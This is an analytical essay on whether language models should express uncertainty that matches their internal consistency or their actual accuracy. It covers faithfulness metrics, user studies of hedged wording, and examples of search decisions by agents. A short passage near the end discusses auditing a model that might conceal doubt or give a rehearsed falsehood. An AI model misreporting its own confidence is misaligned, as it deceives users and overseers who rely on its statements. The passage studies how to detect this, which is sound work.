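For the Obama reply, S is 0.6 and B is 0.65. The product is 0.16 if both repeats agree with the claim, −0.24 if only one does and 0.36 if neither does. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these average 0.0025, which is 0.05². A single product is far too noisy to judge a single claim. Averaged over thousands of questions, though, the products give the mean squared gap, and sampling noise doesn't inflate the result as it inflates absolute gaps. (Both equations follow from the definitions and don't come from a published source.)

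The older literature also contains two warnings for anyone designing a faithfulness score. The first, mentioned earlier, is that scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome rewards claims of certainty. The usual faithfulness score also uses a distance, so it has the same fault when there are very few repeats. With three repeats and a true agreement rate of 0.85, the expected distance is 0.18 when the model states 0.85 and only 0.15 when it sounds certain. With 20 repeats, the fault almost disappears.

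The other warning is that many proper scores have no single zero point for skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score in a large class can give every unskilled forecaster the same expected result, and they suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled strategy available. The same advice suits cMFG, where constant wording can score anything from 0.50 to 0.75.

Scoring each claim separately is not as new as it sounds. Murphy and Epstein's definition of hedging already applied to each forecast, and sincerity applies to each assertion. Estimating B from only 20 replies gives a user no guarantee about the particular hedge she reads, although Yona and colleagues call faithfulness a guarantee for each individual answer.

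The use of ordinary wording also has precedents. In 2020, Mielke and colleagues compared how confident chatbots sounded with whether their answers were correct, and people have judged one another's sincerity from ordinary sentences for much longer. The combination is new, in that an evaluator can now measure how far the confidence expressed in a single ordinary sentence is from an estimate of the speaker's own confidence, without knowing whether the sentence is true.

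### The case for faithfulness when errors are hard to spot

Yona and colleagues' argument for requiring faithfulness starts from the pessimistic premise that models may never be able to separate their right answers from their wrong ones very well. Most of the published AUROC values they collected for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. These are older models, but the researchers say that no method reported for such tasks comes near 0.95.

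In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right answers. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, Beta(1.8, 1) and Beta(1, 1.3), and recalibrated the scores so that only poor discrimination could affect the result.

For 1,000 questions, the model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. To get down to 50 wrong answers, it has to withhold 390 right ones, which leaves 360. The 5 percent is a share of all 1,000 questions, including those the model no longer answers. Of the 410 answers users still see, about 12 percent are wrong. If the target were an error rate of 5 percent among the answers given, then with the same two distributions the model would have to withhold about 97 percent of its right answers. The published figure therefore understates how many right answers are lost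 if users want to be able to trust the answers the model does give.

Yona and colleagues report that the loss falls to about 28 percent at an AUROC of 0.85 and drops below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

They propose instead that the model give all 1,000 answers and hedge the doubtful ones. Suppose the model has 60 percent confidence in each answer in a group, and 60 percent of them are right. To eliminate errors, it would have to withhold the whole group. If it can hedge, it can offer them all as hypotheses, so the user gets the right answers along with a warning about the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently.

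They also argue that faithfulness is achievable in a way that perfect accuracy isn't, because it requires only information that follows from the model's own weights. They call this a "fully observable, closed-loop problem". Brooks and Doswell make much the same point about people when they remark that consistency is completely under the forecaster's control.

Faithful calibration is harder to achieve in practice than this suggests, and Yona and colleagues list several reasons. Training examples are fixed, but the right hedge depends on the model's current state. An example that teaches "probably 1961" becomes unfaithful once further training has made the model sure of the date. Training a model to follow instructions also tends to make it more consistent and confident than the base model, which can erase the uncertainty it should be expressing. And a single number doesn't show the user why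 the model is unsure. "It depends which release you mean" and "I don't remember" call for different responses, even if B is 0.5 for both.

The larger difficulty is that hedges don't improve discrimination. A user who acts only on strongly worded answers will lose the same right answers that the model would have withheld. But hedges let each user choose the threshold. Someone settling a bet can accept a weak "probably", and someone checking a drug dose can reject it, whereas a model that withholds answers has to apply one threshold to both. This is a benefit, but it moves the trade-off to the user, so Yona and colleagues go too far when they say the trade-off dissolves.

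The benefit of faithfulness also depends on whether the answers are correct, although its definition doesn't. The answers given with 60 percent confidence are useful because 60 percent of them are right. If only 20 percent were right, the same hedges would be equally faithful but would mislead people who relied on them. Patients trust the doctor in the analogy partly because her firm diagnoses are usually correct.

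### Objections to making it a goal

Yona and colleagues consider the worry that research on expressing uncertainty faithfully would take resources away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two goals complement each other and that developers already have strong reasons to improve models' knowledge. This seems broadly right, because a more knowledgeable model has less uncertainty to express, and faithful wording conveys the uncertainty that remains.

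If models already represent the truth internally, as some researchers believe, it would be premature to settle for models that express their doubt faithfully. Yona and colleagues think it is worth looking for such a representation, but they doubt that a single one covers the whole range of obscure facts. They add that the signals needed for faithfulness are available now, and cite the finding that reasoning models express their confidence better, even though such models sometimes make more errors. This finding doesn't support their claim well, because Yoon and colleagues, whom they cite, compared stated confidence with correctness and so found an improvement in classical calibration.

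Their weakest answer is to the objection that some errors are stable. They accept that a confident error remains a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one". This concession matters more if stable errors are common. On questions where at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong nearly half the time. Perfect faithfulness would leave many hallucinations on questions like those, even under the narrower definition.

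Another natural objection to faithfulness is that people who ask when Obama was born want the date, and few of them care how often the model would repeat its answer. Yona and colleagues reply that a user can act on honest doubt whether or not the model turns out to be right. That is true of doubt but much less clear for confidence, because a user who hears "I am confident" will usually take it as a reason to believe the answer.

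They also discuss the complaint that users prefer decisive answers and see hedging as incompetence. They reply that they aren't proposing hedges for creative work, and that in a long reply the model can flag one date or one line of code as uncertain without interrupting the rest. Experiments are needed to find out how hedges affect people's decisions.

### What people do with a hedge

In the preregistered study *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions. Some participants could see replies from a fictional search engine built on a language model, and the replies expressed uncertainty in different ways. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of the system's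 wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

So people may like a hedging system less and still do better with it. In Murphy's terms, the study measured value, which neither ECE nor cMFG measures.

The exact words matter a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the share of people who relied on an answer after each of many openings:

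| Opening words | Share who relied (percent) |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0 |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4 |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52 |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68 |
| I am sure it's | 84 |
| I am certain it's | 96 |

People seem to respond to broad differences in wording more than to fine ones. Openings that combined "maybe" with an admission of doubt had reliance rates between 0 and 8 percent, while those that claimed any degree of sureness had rates of at least 52 percent. This is a problem for any scheme that tries to convey fine differences in confidence. A model with a B of 0.45 that writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's 1961" may be close to faithful, but almost nobody will use the answer, even if it is right nearly half the time. "I'm not sure" was also by far the most common expression of doubt from the chat models in the study.

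The shares are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. A share of 68 percent means that about two thirds of people decided to use the answer, not that they gave it a 68 percent chance of being right.

Later work points in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues say in their survey that better metacognitive sensitivity and faithful expression of confidence improve users' "perception of model accuracy". This could mean that users judge the model's accuracy more correctly or that they rate it higher, and only the former is clearly good. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide that draws on Kim and colleagues, recommends first-person hedges to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

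These experiments show that hedges affect reliance, but they don't show that faithful hedges serve people better than calibrated ones. The search engine in Kim and colleagues' study was fictional, so it had no intrinsic confidence for its wording to match. A direct test would show two groups the same answers, with hedges based on agreement rates for one and success rates for the other, and compare the quality of their decisions. The groups would see different wording only where the agreement and success rates differ.

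### An answer repeated 95 percent of the time and right 60 percent

Suppose a model gives the same answer in 95 percent of its replies to a certain kind of question, and such answers are right 60 percent of the time. The model could sound certain, state its agreement rate or state its success rate:

| Stated confidence | Gap from agreement | Gap from success rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
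| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.24 |

A user deciding whether to act needs 0.60. Suppose that by acting she gains one unit if the answer is right and loses three if it is wrong, so she should act only if the probability that it is right is above 75 percent. If she believes 0.95, she will act and expect to gain 0.80 units, but on average she will lose 0.60 units. Both numbers lead to the same decision if the loss from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the gain from a right one, in which case she should act, or more than 19 times the gain, in which case she shouldn't. Most serious decisions probably fall in between.

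The wording of an answer can also lead readers to follow wrong answers or pass up right ones. A model this consistent might write "I am certain". If readers behaved like the people in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 96 percent would then rely on the answer, and about 38 in every 100 would follow a wrong one. With "I'm not sure, maybe it's", only about two in 100 would follow a wrong answer, but 58 would pass up a right one. Stating "60 percent" would help readers choose according to their own stakes better than either phrase does.

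An auditor who wants to know whether the model misreports its own state should compare its stated confidence with its internal confidence of 0.95. By that standard, a model that sounds certain is almost perfectly honest, with a gap of 0.05, while one that says "60 percent" has a gap of 0.35. It is strange to rate the more useful statement as less honest. A human expert who feels sure, but remembers that she has been wrong on two in five such questions, can honestly say "60 percent" because her considered opinion, unlike her first impression, takes account of her record.

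The auditor can avoid the problem by asking for two probabilities, that the model would repeat the answer and that the answer is true. If the correct figures are 95 and 60 percent, a model that gives 95 percent for both has described its own behaviour correctly but overrated its knowledge, which is a different fault from concealing doubt. Neither question would expose a rehearsed falsehood, so an auditor who suspects deception also needs evidence from the model's internals or from situations in which the model has less reason to lie.

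An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a search engine, has to decide when its own answer is good enough. Yona and colleagues argue that access to search makes faithful uncertainty more important, because an agent that doesn't detect its own uncertainty will search for facts it already has and not for those it lacks. They also want agents to weigh retrieved information against their prior beliefs.

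In the conflict case, agreement would mislead the agent on both. Suppose searching yields the right answer 90 percent of the time, and each search reduces the payoff by 5 percent of the value of a right answer. Searching is worth 0.85. An agent that trusts its agreement rate of 0.95 compares the two numbers and answers from memory, although answering from memory is worth only 0.60.

Suppose the agent searches anyway and the source contradicts its answer. Assume for simplicity that one of the two answers is right and that the source and the model err independently. If the agent starts at 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of its answer. The source is right nine times in ten, so its disagreement divides those odds by nine. That leaves a probability of 68 percent, and the agent keeps its answer. If it started at 0.60, it would end at 14 percent and accept the correction. Agreement is still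 useful because it is available for every question and can show which ones to look up first. But the developer should convert it into a success rate, using similar questions with known answers, before comparing it with the cost of a search.

Often nobody has such an answer key. People who study expert judgement face the same problem with court sentences and examination grades, and sometimes check instead whether an expert treats like cases alike. For a language model, disagreement among repeated answers is more informative than agreement. If a question has one right answer, the share of replies that are right can't be larger than the share that give the most common answer. If the most common answer makes up 40 percent of replies, at least 60 percent of replies are wrong. If it makes up 95 percent, as many as 95 percent may be right, or none. It is therefore reasonable to require a model to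 hedge whenever its repeated answers conflict, on any subject and without an answer key. Allowing it to sound certain because they agree requires evidence that answers of that kind are usually true.
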